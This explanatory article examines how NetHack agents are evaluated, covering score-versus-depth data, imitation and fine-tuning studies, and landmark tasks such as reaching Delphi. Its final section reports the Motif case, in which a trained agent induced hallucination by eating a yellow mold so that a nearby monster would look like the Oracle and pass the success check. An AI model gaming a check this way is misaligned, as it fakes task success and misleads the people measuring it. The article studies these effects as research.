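The results for individual roles fit this explanation. In *Katakomba*, Kurenkov, Tarasov and colleagues (2023) divided AutoAscend's recorded games by character type and sampled an average of 680 games per type. The table gives their figures for human characters, with scores rounded to whole points.

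| Role | Median score | Median dungeon level at death |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 2,043 | 1 |
| Tourist | 2,555 | 1 |
| Rogue | 3,006 | 1 |
| Wizard | 3,133 | 1 |
| Archeologist | 4,803 | 2 |
| Priest | 5,367 | 2 |
| Ranger | 6,168 | 2 |
| Knight | 6,305 | 3 |
| Samurai | 7,850 | 4 |
| Caveman | 8,152 | 4 |
| Monk | 11,356 | 4 |
| Valkyrie | 11,403 | 4 |
| Barbarian | 11,964 | 4 |

The four roles that typically died on level 1 had median scores well below 5,120, and the five that typically died on level 4 had medians well above it. Score and depth rise together here largely because AutoAscend's rule requires its characters to earn about 5,000 points before they start going down. For an agent like RAPH, which apparently tried to stay on level 1 throughout, a score of 6,000 would not indicate that it had gone deeper.

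Piterbarg and colleagues found that AutoAscend's games fell into two groups. In one, the character spent a very long time on level 1 and never went deeper. In the other, it went down quickly, in some cases as far as level 11. The average deepest level over 3,402 games was 3.1, which describes neither group well. The programmers had also written code to solve the boulder puzzles in Sokoban, with a check for monsters disguised as boulders, but the bot never used it in a sample of about 4,300 games.

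Jeurissen and colleagues later tried part of AutoAscend's plan on NetPlay, their language-model agent, which ran on GPT-4 and played Valkyries. They told it to stay on the first two dungeon levels until it reached experience level 8, and also advised it on eating, using altars and not getting stuck.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 20 | 10 |
| Average score | 285 | 405 |
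| Average depth | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Average experience level | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Average length in turns | 1,292 | 2,627 |

With the advice, the agent's average score rose, its average depth fell, and it often starved. With so few games, the higher score could easily be chance, and the other advice may have contributed. The lower depth is less surprising, since the researchers had told the agent to stay near the top.

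### The rare deep runs

A few games in the contest went much better than the median game. About 1 in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, and similar proportions reached dungeon level 10 and experience level 10, though usually not all in the same game. The contest's results page quotes a NetHack enthusiast, ToneHack, who was encouraged to see agents go more than 20 levels deep and score over 100,000 points.

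Even in a game like that, points for depth would make up at most about an eighth of the total. But these agents had survived in parts of the dungeon that the others never reached, and their games may have been the most informative of the contest for anyone interested in winning NetHack. Those games had almost no effect on the ranking, because an agent's median would have been the same if its best 5% of games had all ended at 12,000 points instead.

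### The organisers' verdict

After the contest, the organisers wrote on the results page that score and ascension are "not always well-aligned" and that the contest's objective might need a rethink. Hambro and colleagues are blunter in their report, writing that many teams "indulged in strategies that optimised in-game score" at the expense of going deeper into the dungeon. This seems a little harsh, because the launch announcement had encouraged entrants to train their agents on the ranking rule.

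The organisers still wanted to judge agents by their typical performance across all roles, but they were less committed to using the in-game score. For future contests, Hambro and colleagues suggested recording the achievements a character earns, as the Junethack tournament for human players does. They thought this might better steer agents toward winning, but they did not re-rank the 2021 entries by achievements.

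## What agents trained on the score, or on copies of high-scoring play, learn

Researchers have trained most neural NetHack agents either by rewarding them for raising the score or by having them copy AutoAscend, the bot that won the 2021 contest. Many agents of both kinds hardly leave the first level. The most detailed evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Agents trained since then have gone further, but their designers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what helped.

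### Copying AutoAscend

The first clones of AutoAscend scored far below the bot, which averaged about 10,000 points. In 2022, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues trained a clone that averaged 1,059 points as a human Monk and 554 with randomly drawn characters. In 2023, Piterbarg and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Their clone averaged 1,318 points with random characters, or 1,551 when they combined cloning with reinforcement learning.

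Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack*, asked whether larger networks and more recorded games would close the gap. They trained networks with between 10,000 and 500 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to predict AutoAscend's next action, then had each one play 1,000 games. For the best network at each budget, the average score rose smoothly with C, the amount of computation used in training:

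score ∝ C^0.55

Ten times as much computation gave about 3.5 times the score. From this trend, Tuyls and colleagues estimated that a clone could match AutoAscend with 43 million parameters and 144 billion recorded steps. A second method gave 17 million parameters and 362 billion steps. They then spent about 11 days training a network of 30 million parameters on 115 billion steps.

| Clone of AutoAscend | Average score, random characters | Average score, human Monk |
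|---|---|---|
| Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues | 554 | 1,059 |
| Piterbarg and colleagues | 1,318 | 1,974 |
| Tuyls and colleagues, first version | 2,740 | 5,218 |
| Tuyls and colleagues, later version | not given | 7,784 |

Tuyls and colleagues suggest that the score is a natural measure of performance because it rises so smoothly with computation. This smoothness is useful for forecasting, but we would also expect it from a total made up of many small rewards for kills. An agent could raise its score steadily for a long time without ever going downstairs.

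They also trained Monks from scratch on the score and extended the resulting curve to the human average of about 127,000 points. Depending on the method, the forecast was 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps of play, or 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. This forecast seems much less reliable than the one for clones. A few wins account for most of the human average, so the curve would have to keep its shape through parts of the game that none of these agents had come near. The training games also stopped after 5,000 steps, so an agent would need to average about 25 points per step to reach 127,000.

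### Why the best clone stayed on level 1

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started from the 5,218-point clone in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They found that the clone rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend's human Monks typically died on level 4.

They attribute the difference to small copying errors. A clone learns what AutoAscend did in the situations AutoAscend got into. If the clone makes a slightly different move, it ends up in a slightly different situation, for which it has fewer examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake. These errors can build up over the thousands of steps before AutoAscend would go downstairs.

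As a hypothetical example, suppose the clone has a 1 in 10,000 chance on every step of making a fatal mistake that AutoAscend would not have made. Its chance of getting through 20,000 steps without one is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%. A network could therefore agree with the bot almost all the time and still reach the deeper levels in only about one game in seven.

AutoAscend's plan makes the problem worse. Its characters need about 5,120 points' worth of kills before they leave level 1, and the clone averaged 5,218 points. Many of the clone's games may have ended around when AutoAscend would have started down. If so, much of the clone's shallow play accurately copied the first part of the plan, and the clone did not survive long enough to reach the second part.

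The clone may also have been bad at recognizing when to leave a level. Going downstairs takes one keystroke among many thousands, and cloning trains a network to predict keystrokes well on average, so missing that one barely raises the training loss. Wołczyk and colleagues say the clone failed to capture some of AutoAscend's long-term strategy, which fits this explanation. The average score doesn't show how many characters died too early and how many lived long enough to descend but stayed where they were.

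### Training the clone further on the score

Wołczyk and colleagues then fine-tuned the clone, continuing its training by reinforcement learning with the increase in score as the reward. Its score fell from 5,000 points to an average of 647, below the 776 of a network trained from scratch on the score.

They attribute this to the network forgetting skills it was not using. The same parameters control its behaviour everywhere in the dungeon, so training that improves play on level 1 also changes what the agent would do on level 4. Because the agent is rarely on level 4, harmful changes go uncorrected, and it may have to relearn the level when it gets there.

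To test this, they had AutoAscend play until it first reached level 4 or Sokoban, the branch of boulder puzzles, and saved 200 games at each point. They loaded these games at intervals during training and let the agent take over. On level 4 they measured how many points the agent added. In Sokoban they counted how many pits it filled with boulders, which clears the way through each puzzle.

The plain fine-tuned agent lost its Sokoban skill because solving the puzzles brings no immediate points, so it shifted toward behaviour that scored sooner. Completing Sokoban gives a character equipment that helps for the rest of the game. With the discount factor of 0.999999 used in training, a reward 10,000 steps away kept 99% of its value, but the agent almost never got far enough to receive these later rewards and so could not learn from them.

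The clone had earned most of its 5,000 points on level 1, so forgetting the deeper levels can't fully explain the fall in its score. It must also have become worse at level 1. Perhaps it forgot how to handle the later part of a long stay there, when its character is stronger and meets stronger monsters.

#### Preserving what the clone knew

Wołczyk and colleagues tried three ways of preventing the forgetting:

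- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most to the clone's behaviour.
- Rehearsal keeps training the agent to make the clone's choices in situations from recorded AutoAscend games. They used about 8,000 games with human Monks.
- Kickstarting penalises the agent for departing from the clone's choices in situations that the agent itself meets. The penalty fades as training goes on.

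The table gives averages from the end of training, over 1,000 games for each training run. All of the agents played human Monks.

| Training | Score | Dungeon level | Experience level | Gold | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 4.1 | 5 | 6,696 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 | 2.7 | 9 | 7,756 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 | 6.3 | 217 | 16,725 |
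| With rehearsal | 7,610 | 1.70 | 7.3 | 582 | 22,895 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 7.7 | 857 | 24,436 |

Kickstarting roughly doubled the clone's score, and the agent also went deeper. This is the best evidence in these experiments that score and depth can rise together, since the five agents rank in the same order by score and by dungeon level. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also switched off a bonus for varied behaviour in the runs that preserved the clone's skills.

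The extra depth added almost nothing to the score directly. An average dungeon level of 2.66 is worth about 83 points, and 857 gold pieces are worth at most 857 points, so more than 90% of the 10,588 points must have come from elsewhere, mostly from kills. Going deeper may have helped indirectly, because the kickstarted agent survived only 7% more turns than the one with rehearsal but earned about 30% more points per turn. It may have been killing more valuable monsters, or it may just have fought better.

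AutoAscend's rule of going down at experience level 8 probably explains part of the link between score and depth, as it did in the bot's own games. The kickstarted agent began as a copy of the bot, and its characters averaged experience level 7.7, so many of them probably advanced far enough to leave dungeon level 1.

Scores also varied widely between games. Some of the kickstarted agent's games reached 50,000 points, while many ended at around 1,000. The agent had the highest average score and went deepest, but it was not the best at Sokoban. Its own early games contained no Sokoban levels, so kickstarting gave it no practice on them, whereas the other agent kept training on AutoAscend's solutions through rehearsal. In ordinary play the kickstarted agent filled an average of 0.04 Sokoban pits per game, or one every 25 games.

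### Does a higher score mean more progress?

In an appendix, Wołczyk and colleagues call the score a "reliable proxy for game progress", because agents with higher scores almost always did better on the paper's other measures. But in another appendix they write that training for the score is "likely not perfectly aligned with solving the game".

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper among several that note how easily an agent can raise its score by killing weak monsters on level 1. It doesn't cite a specific passage, but the closest is probably the description of the clone that scored over 5,000 points and rarely left that level. The clone shows that very shallow play can earn a fairly high score, but it is weaker evidence that rewarding the score causes shallow play, because cloning used no reward.

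The score is reasonably reliable for comparing the five agents in the table, which had the same character and the same type of network, but much less reliable for comparing agents across studies. The Monks that Küttler and colleagues trained on the score in 2020 averaged 748 points and reached dungeon level 5.4. The kickstarted agent had 14 times their score but went half as deep. The agent that Wołczyk and colleagues trained from scratch scored 776, almost the same as the 2020 Monks, but hardly ever left level 1.

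That last comparison shows especially clearly why depth is hard to infer from score. One agent earned about 750 points by descending quickly, and the other earned about as many by spending nearly 7,000 turns near the entrance. A network rewarded for score might therefore learn to play either way.

### How much the interface explains

An agent may also play badly because it can't see or do what it needs to. In an ICLR blog post on the NLE from April 2026, researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford argue that the usual setup makes many basic actions very difficult or impossible. For example, NetHack opens a menu when a character picks something from a pile, takes an item out of a container or casts a spell, but the original network for the NLE could not see menus. Some later networks saw only the part of the screen around the character, so they could see a menu only when the character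 was near the top right corner.

An agent in that position may not know that a menu is open, so when it tries to walk, it instead selects items from a list it can't see. Using its possessions is hard too. To throw something, it must choose from a list of letters, such as "abh", and match each letter to an entry in its inventory, which many networks could not see either. The agent also had no direct way of knowing its character's role.

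The researchers added readable menus, a permanent view of the inventory and information about the role. They also let the agent choose a menu entry by its position in the list. They tested several of the changes separately in small custom-built tasks, and the changes worked there. In one task, the agent had to pick up the right gem from a pile of two. In another, it had to check whether its ring protected against fire or cold before choosing which monsters to fight.

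In the full game, all the changes together led to what the post calls a "modest" improvement. The researchers measured exploration with the scout task, so the result is not direct evidence about agents trained on the score. Still, it makes it unlikely that the interface was the main reason agents stayed near the entrance.

Other evidence supports this. AutoAscend also played through the NLE and still took its Monks to level 4. The language-model agent NetPlay received the game as text, which avoids most of these problems, but it didn't get far down either. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the Monk partly because it doesn't require the agent to manage an inventory, so being unable to see the inventory is unlikely to explain their agents' shallow play.

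The interface may matter more for stronger agents. A character that dies on level 2 has had little use for spells or containers, which it would need constantly to win the game. The later version of Tuyls and colleagues' study offers weak evidence for this. They let the clone see its inventory, as AutoAscend could, and its average score as a Monk rose from 5,218 to 7,784 points. But they also changed the type of network and trained it on much longer stretches of play, so it is unclear how much the inventory contributed.

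Matthews and colleagues gave their agents the full set of actions, unlike most earlier work. The agents learned to type a number before a command, which let them rest for 99 turns with three keystrokes. Being able to rest so easily should give a wounded character a better chance of surviving the next level.

### How much the reward explains

The ICLR blog post attributes camping on early levels to the reward and recommends the scout task as a replacement. It reports, as a qualitative impression, that agents trained on scout went much deeper and did not linger on those levels.

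In the 2020 experiments by Küttler and colleagues, however, agents playing as Monks reached about the same depth with either reward. Those agents were weak, and the score may discourage exploration only in agents that have learned to survive near the entrance.

How researchers adjust the score before training on it may also matter. Wołczyk and colleagues list a cap of 10 on each reward among their settings. If the cap applied to the raw change in score, reaching a new level, killing a gnome and killing a black pudding would each have earned 10, only 2.5 times as much as killing a newt. An agent would then have had very little reason to look for more valuable monsters further down.

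Wołczyk and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999999, which might also help explain why the agent trained from scratch did so poorly. Matthews and colleagues found that a simple agent trained on the scout task did better as they raised the discount factor to 0.9995, but its performance collapsed at higher values, probably because its estimates of distant rewards became too noisy. However, the two studies used different rewards.

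The blog post also argues that an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never win, because there are always more monsters to kill. This is true if the agent can kill them without risk. If it has some chance of dying on each turn, it should eventually choose to win, at least under the game's own rule that a standard win doubles the score.

Suppose an agent has S points, earns r points per turn, has a chance h of dying each turn and can win whenever it likes. Winning now gives it 2S. If it waits one more turn and then wins, it expects about 2S + 2r − hS, because it might die and lose the doubling. Waiting is worthwhile only while S is below about 2r/h. At one point per turn and a 1 in 40,000 risk of death, the agent should win once it has about 80,000 points. The score would still reward it for wasting many turns before winning, and the doubling gives an agent that can't yet win no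 incentive to finish. The blog post is therefore still right in practice that the scout reward runs out once an agent has seen the whole dungeon, and that a fixed bonus for winning could then be enough to make it finish the game.

### How much the agents' weakness explains

The experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues give the clearest evidence that skill matters. All five agents had the same reward and interface, but their average dungeon level ranged from 1.02 to 2.66, and those that kept more of the clone's skills went deeper.

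More training and better methods have since helped. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* describes hierarchical agents, in which a controller switches between behaviours that each have their own reward. After 30 billion training steps, these agents did much better than agents without a hierarchy. Matthews and colleagues let the controller blend the rewards as well as switch between them, and trained for 40 billion steps. Their best agent often reached the Gnomish Mines and the Oracle, and sometimes found Sokoban.

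Matthews and colleagues found little sign that the hierarchy improved long-term planning. Changing how much the controller valued distant rewards hardly affected the results, and they think the agent benefited mainly from trying a wider range of behaviour. Since they also used the scout reward and the full set of actions, we can't tell from their results how far an equally capable agent would have gone if they had trained it on the score.

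However, weakness is a poor explanation for why the kickstarted agent still stayed on early levels. Its characters survived for more than 24,000 turns on average, about as long as some experts take to win, but their average dungeon level was below 3.

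## Tasks that ask an agent to reach a landmark

An agent that survives for thousands of turns near the entrance can earn a good score, but it fails a test that requires it to reach a deeper location. The NLE already included two such tests, the staircase and Oracle tasks. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces nine tasks for the early part of the game and leaves the score out of its results. The tasks test an agent, also called MaestroMotif, that takes instructions in ordinary language.

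### Why the designers dropped the score

Klissarov and colleagues criticized the NLE's score task because the score has no upper limit and because agents can earn many points by staying on early levels and killing weak monsters. They cite experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues for the second point. They also did not use the staircase and pet tasks, because earlier agents had solved both.

NetHack's score has no upper limit, so an agent can keep adding points by repeating something it already does easily. Without that problem, the lack of a limit would not be a serious fault, since long jump distances have no limit either and still rank jumpers well. It also means that there is no total at which researchers could call the task solved.

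To replace the score, Klissarov and colleagues looked at how people describe the game. They used an illustrated guide by the player Dion Moult, which covers landmarks that nearly everyone comes across while making progress, and chose three: the Gnomish Mines, Minetown and Delphi (the Oracle's level). Another player, Ais523, sees Delphi in much the same way, and writes in *Dungeon Overhaul Proposal*, a suggested redesign of the game, that one purpose of the level is to provide "a milestone in the very early game".

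In the NLE's version of the task, the agent has to find the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues instead count arrival on her level, Delphi, because a player can win without dealing with her but has to get past her level. A character who takes the stairs can't avoid it, though some magic can carry a character past several levels at once. Reaching Delphi is easier than finding the Oracle because the agent doesn't have to search the level, so results for the two tasks are not comparable.

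### The nine tasks

Three of the tasks ask the agent to reach a place: the entrance to the Mines, Minetown, or Delphi. The result is the percentage of games in which the agent gets there. The entrance to the Mines is the nearest of the three. NetHackWiki's *Minetown* places the town on the third or fourth level of the Mines, between dungeon levels 5 and 8, which is about as deep as Delphi.

In another three tasks, the agent interacts with shopkeepers and altars, mostly to learn about the character's possessions. NetHack hides some of the properties of most items. A character who picks up a ring doesn't know what its magic does or whether it is cursed, and using a cursed item can be fatal. An altar reveals whether an item is blessed, cursed or neither. A shopkeeper's offer for an item helps identify its type, and may be enough to tell a wand of death from a wand of enlightenment. The results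 are counts of the transactions the agent completed, the items it got a price for, and the items it checked for curses.

The last three are composite tasks, which combine several goals in one instruction. The agent has to meet all of them, usually in a set order, and the result is again the percentage of games in which it succeeds.

### How MaestroMotif works

Klissarov and colleagues began by describing five skills in words. The Discoverer explores the current level, fights monsters and collects items. The Descender looks for stairs down and the Ascender for stairs up. The Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify items.

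For each skill, they then had the language model Llama 3.1 compare pairs of short descriptions of play and choose the better match. They used these choices to train a reward function for each skill, then trained a neural network on those rewards by reinforcement learning. The training did not use the in-game score.

A larger version of Llama wrote code to decide when the agent should switch from one skill to another. It wrote new code for each new task from a description of the task, and the skills received no further training. For an instruction to reach Delphi, for example, it wrote a program that mainly uses the Descender skill.

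The researchers compared MaestroMotif with four alternatives. In the first, Llama chose the actions directly. Each of the other three trained an agent on a different reward, which took several days of GPU computing per task. Motif used a single reward for the whole task, based on Llama's preferences. Another method rewarded situations whose text resembled the task's description, and the last rewarded completing the task, with the in-game score as an additional reward.

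| Task | MaestroMotif | Llama choosing actions | Motif | Text similarity | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions, average number | 0.66 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Items priced, average number | 0.47 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses, average number | 1.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

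MaestroMotif's figures are averages over nine runs, from three rounds of skill training and three versions of the code. Results vary far more between methods than between runs. The figures for Llama choosing actions reflect the language models of 2024, and two years later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra won the whole game.

The agent trained on the task reward plus the score is the most relevant for judging the score, and it did very badly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the score's effect, because Klissarov and colleagues did not report an agent trained on the task reward alone. An agent that never reaches Delphi learns nothing from a reward for getting there. The score gives such an agent something to learn from, but most of what it can learn is how to kill nearby monsters. The text-similarity agent, which did not use the score, also reached the Mines in only 3% of games.

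Even a landmark that is good for judging a finished agent can be a poor reward for training one, because a weak agent reaches it too rarely to learn from it.

Minetown was much harder to reach than Delphi, although it is no deeper. The agent has to find the right staircase to enter the Mines, and NetHackWiki's *Gnomish Mines* warns that a level there is often "substantially harder" than one in the main dungeon. Its advice for surviving the Mines applies more to human, orcish and elven characters than to dwarves and gnomes. Readers therefore need to know the character's race to interpret a success rate for Minetown, just as they need to know the role to interpret a score.

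### The composite tasks

Only MaestroMotif completed any of the composite tasks. Motif, the text-similarity agent and the agent that used Llama to choose actions each had a success rate of 0% on all three.

| Task | What the agent has to do | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Exit | Alternate between the first three levels until it has at least 20 gold pieces and has killed 25 monsters, then try to quit the game | 24.8% |
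| Level Up & Sell | Stay on the first level until experience level 4, then find a shopkeeper and sell an item, then survive another 300 steps | 7.1% |
| Discovery Hunger | Find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach Delphi | 7.9% |

Golden Exit is an odd task for a set meant to replace the score. An agent that passes it has stayed near the entrance, killed a couple of dozen monsters and quit, which is roughly what the organisers of the 2021 contest complained about. Level Up & Sell starts with a shorter version of AutoAscend's plan of waiting on level 1. Klissarov and colleagues wanted to know whether a system that people control through language can follow complicated instructions. Both tasks make sense as tests of that, but passing them is not good evidence of progress toward winning.

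Discovery Hunger is more useful for that purpose. The agent has to find the Mines, a side branch, survive there for a few hundred turns until its character is hungry, find something to eat, climb back to the main dungeon and go down several more levels to Delphi. On separate tasks, MaestroMotif reached the Mines in 46% of games and Delphi in 29%, so if the two were independent, it would reach both in about 13%. It completed Discovery Hunger in 7.9% of games, which is fairly close considering that it also had to eat in the Mines.

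Much of the agent's long-term planning for this task took place before the game started. Llama's instructions described how the Mines connect to the main dungeon and directed it to use the Discoverer to find food, then hurry to Delphi without exploring. The code Llama wrote in response works well for reaching Delphi by the stairs, but it never checks whether the character has arrived. It keeps sending the character down until dungeon level 9, the deepest level where Delphi can be.

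When an agent fails a composite task, the result also shows little about what went wrong. An agent that found the Mines, ate, climbed back and died one level above Delphi gets the same result as one that died on level 1. With weak agents, nearly every result will be zero. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by also recording how many steps the agent completed.

### Score-maximising agents on the same tasks

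Klissarov and colleagues also used the three navigation tasks and the three interaction tasks to compare MaestroMotif with agents that other methods had trained for a high score. Those agents collected plenty of points but rarely reached the landmarks or did anything useful with shopkeepers and altars. This was true even of agents that had learned by copying an expert.

The agents did not all have the same commands. In the version of the NLE usually used for trained agents, an agent can give the command to eat, but its character cannot eat most of what it is carrying, and the same is true of drinking potions. Klissarov and colleagues added a command that makes the character eat or drink one of its items at random. All the agents they trained themselves used this modified set of commands, while the cloned agents had a larger set. This makes the comparison less exact, but the extra commands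 would probably have helped the cloned agents if they made any difference, so they are unlikely to explain their poor results.

A more serious limitation is that the score-maximising agents were not trying to do these tasks. MaestroMotif received new code written specifically for each task, while each score-maximising agent played the same way throughout. The score gives no points for learning that a ring is cursed. Selling items does earn some points, since gold counts toward the total, but an agent would have to reach a shop to discover this. We therefore can't tell from this test whether high-scoring agents could reach Delphi if trained to.

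The test shows that a high score is weak evidence that an agent has reached these places, which matters more to anyone using the score to rank agents. Klissarov and colleagues go a little further and conclude that maximising the score doesn't match the preferences of the NetHack community. That seems likely, but they inferred those preferences largely from one guide to the game.

### What makes a good landmark task

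The problems with the score suggest five rules for choosing landmark tasks. The landmark should exist in every game. It should be on the route to winning, or close enough that players usually have a good reason to visit it. The result should be yes or no, and repeating the same act should not improve it. A set of tasks should require several kinds of skill, so that an agent with only one can't do well at all of them.

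The table applies the first four rules to the tasks in the MaestroMotif set.

| Task | In every game? | On the route to winning? | Yes-or-no result? | Does repetition help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | Yes | Nearby, on a side branch | Yes | No |
| Minetown | Yes | Nearby, on a side branch | Yes | No |
| Delphi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shop and altar tasks | Shops are not certain | Useful on the way | No | Yes |
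| Golden Exit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Level Up & Sell | Needs a shop | Partly | Yes | No |
| Discovery Hunger | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

Delphi is the only task that fully satisfies all four.

#### Presence in every game

Some well-known places in NetHack would make poor landmarks because players can't reach them in every game. According to the online guide *The Dungeons of Doom*, the Big Room, a level that is one huge open room, has only a 40% chance of appearing, so even a perfect player would fail a test of reaching it in most games. Fort Ludios, a side branch, is not certain to be accessible either. By contrast, the game always creates Delphi, according to NetHackWiki's *Oracle (level)*.

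The shop tasks have this problem to some extent. Minetown usually has more shops than anywhere else, but there is a 1 in 7 chance that the game creates Orcish Town, a version with none. This probably didn't affect MaestroMotif much. It reached Minetown in only 7.2% of games when it was trying to, so it most likely made most of its sales in shops elsewhere. But those shops appear at random, and an agent that finds none fails through bad luck.

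Even a landmark that is always present can be much easier to reach in some games than in others. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of reaching each new dungeon level alive. If Delphi is on level 5, the agent has to descend four times and succeeds in 41% of games (0.8^4). If Delphi is on level 9, it has to descend eight times and succeeds in 17%. If all five possible depths are equally likely, the average is about 28%, which happens to be close to MaestroMotif's result. Researchers therefore need to run many games, or give every agent the same dungeons, before drawing conclusions from a difference of a few percentage points. Ais523's redesign would reduce the variation by always putting Delphi on level 5 or 6.

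#### The route to winning

The Mines are harder to judge by this rule because they are a dead end. According to NetHackWiki's *Mines' End*, their lowest level is between dungeon levels 10 and 13, and characters can't dig through its floor. An agent that keeps going down after entering the Mines will end up deeper than Delphi and will have to climb back out to go any deeper.

Players still have good reasons to visit the Mines. NetHackWiki describes a common plan in which the character goes to the first level of the Mines to take a dwarvish mithril-coat, a very good piece of armour, from one of the inhabitants. The character then gains experience on the way down to Delphi and returns to finish the Mines later. In this plan the visit is valuable because of the armour, but the navigation task ends in success as soon as the character arrives. An agent that collects the armour gets the same result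 as one that dies on the first level a few turns after arriving.

#### Counting and repetition

The interaction tasks come closest to having the same flaw as the score, because an agent can raise its result by checking more items for curses at the same altar, just as it can raise its score by killing more gnomes. The averages also don't show how often an agent succeeds. An average of 1.60 items checked could mean that the agent checked one or two in every game, or 16 in one game out of ten and none in the rest.

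The problem is milder here than with the score, because learning about a second or third item does help the character, and the number of items available to check at any time is limited. Klissarov and colleagues could still have avoided it by reporting the percentage of games in which the agent checked at least one item or made at least one sale. To reward thoroughness, a researcher could set a higher fixed number, such as five items, and record only whether the agent reached it.

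#### Several kinds of skill

If every task in a set measured depth, an agent could pass them all just by hurrying downstairs. The Claude agent described in *Agent Plasticity* reached dungeon level 11 at experience level 1, with almost no ability to fight. The MaestroMotif set avoids this problem fairly well, since it includes finding side branches, going back up, trading and identifying items. However, none of its tasks directly requires a strong character, except Level Up & Sell, which requires a modest experience level.

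Tracking landmarks on different branches together is especially informative. Matthews and colleagues trained several kinds of agent to explore, then recorded how often each one visited the Mines, Delphi and Sokoban in ordinary play. Their simplest agent entered the Mines in fewer than half of its games. They think it had learned to always go down and never turn back, so it never found the Mines once it had passed the entrance. The same type of agent with extra rewards, including one for going up, entered the Mines much more often but still rarely visited Delphi. An earlier hierarchical method tended to favour one branch or the other, depending on the training run. Only their new hierarchical agent visited both branches often.

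These agents would look much more alike if depth were the only measurement. An agent that never goes back up can reach either the Mines or Delphi but not both in the same game, so a test that requires both shows whether it can find its way between branches. Separate tests do not show this. MaestroMotif's success rates of 46% and 29% on them add up to less than 100%, so an agent that never turned back could in principle have achieved them by going to the Mines in some games and to Delphi in the rest. Discovery Hunger shows that MaestroMotif can reach both in one game.

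Sokoban is an even better test, because the agent has to get past Delphi and then take a staircase up. The simplest agent made no real progress toward finding it. The new hierarchical agent found it about twice as often as the next best agent.

Matthews and colleagues also measured all the landmarks in the same games, without telling the agents to go to any of them. This is a fairer way to compare agents trained for different purposes, since none of them receives task instructions, but an agent might be able to reach a landmark and have no reason to go there. Setting the landmark as a task, as Klissarov and colleagues did, better shows what an agent can do, provided all the agents get the same chance to try.

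### Skills that match the tasks

MaestroMotif had an advantage over the other methods because the people who designed its skills also designed the tasks. An agent needs the Descender to reach Delphi, and both the Descender and the Ascender to find the Mines. The Merchant covers both shop tasks. The Worshipper matches its task most closely. Klissarov and colleagues told Llama to prefer play in which the character used altars "primarily for identifying whether items are cursed or blessed", and the task counts how many items the agent identifies this way.

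The MaestroMotif paper also tested whether the other methods only lacked information. Llama and Motif were given all the information MaestroMotif had, including the descriptions of the skills, and Llama also received the switching code. Llama's success rate for reaching the Mines rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, Motif's stayed at 9%, and neither did any better at reaching Delphi or Minetown. Knowing about the skills was not enough, so MaestroMotif's lead must have come largely from having trained them separately.

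That is a point in favour of the method, but it doesn't show how MaestroMotif would do on tasks that its skills don't fit. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can only do what some combination of its skills allows, and they advise designers to choose skills with the desired behaviour in mind. That is reasonable for someone building an agent for a known purpose, but less suitable for a benchmark, where the results are supposed to indicate how an agent would do on tasks that weren't tested.

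This objection applies less to the navigation results than to the others, because any agent has to use stairs to get through the dungeon, but very few would have a separately trained skill for using altars. A stronger test would fix the skills first and then have someone else choose the landmarks. Solving the first level of Sokoban would be a good choice, since every game includes Sokoban and none of the five skills involves pushing boulders.

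## How an agent can pass a landmark test without the skill it stands for

Reaching a landmark is also a proxy for skill. Designers count arrivals at the Oracle to measure how well an agent fights, finds food and searches levels, because it normally has to do all three to get there. But an agent can sometimes pass the test without these skills. It may satisfy the check without going to the Oracle, rush downstairs with a character too weak to survive on the deeper levels, or fall through a hole in the floor.

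### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, reported a striking failure of the NLE's Oracle task. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "You kill the newt!", and trained a reward function on its preferences. They then trained agents on this message reward, on the task's own reward, or on both:

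total reward = 0.1 × message reward + 10 × task reward

The task reward was 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing otherwise. The researchers divided the message reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. The second "You kill the newt!" was worth an eighth of the first, and the total could never exceed about 1.2 times the first reward, however often the message appeared. Unlike the score, the message reward gave the agent little reason to keep killing newts.

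Agents trained on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues, retelling the case in 2026, put the figure at 40%.) But when the researchers looked at what these agents were doing, they found that the character almost never went beyond the first level. The agent had learned to do the following:

1. Stay alive until a yellow mold turned up, which could take thousands of steps.
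2. Kill the mold and immediately eat its corpse, which makes a character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stand next to it without attacking, even though it might attack.
4. Wait until the hallucination made that monster look like the Oracle.

The last step worked because the program tested for success only by checking whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the character's symbol on the map, as D'Oro explains in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*. While a character hallucinates, NetHack draws monsters as other, randomly chosen monsters. The program checked the same altered map that the agent saw, so a different monster drawn as the Oracle could pass the test.

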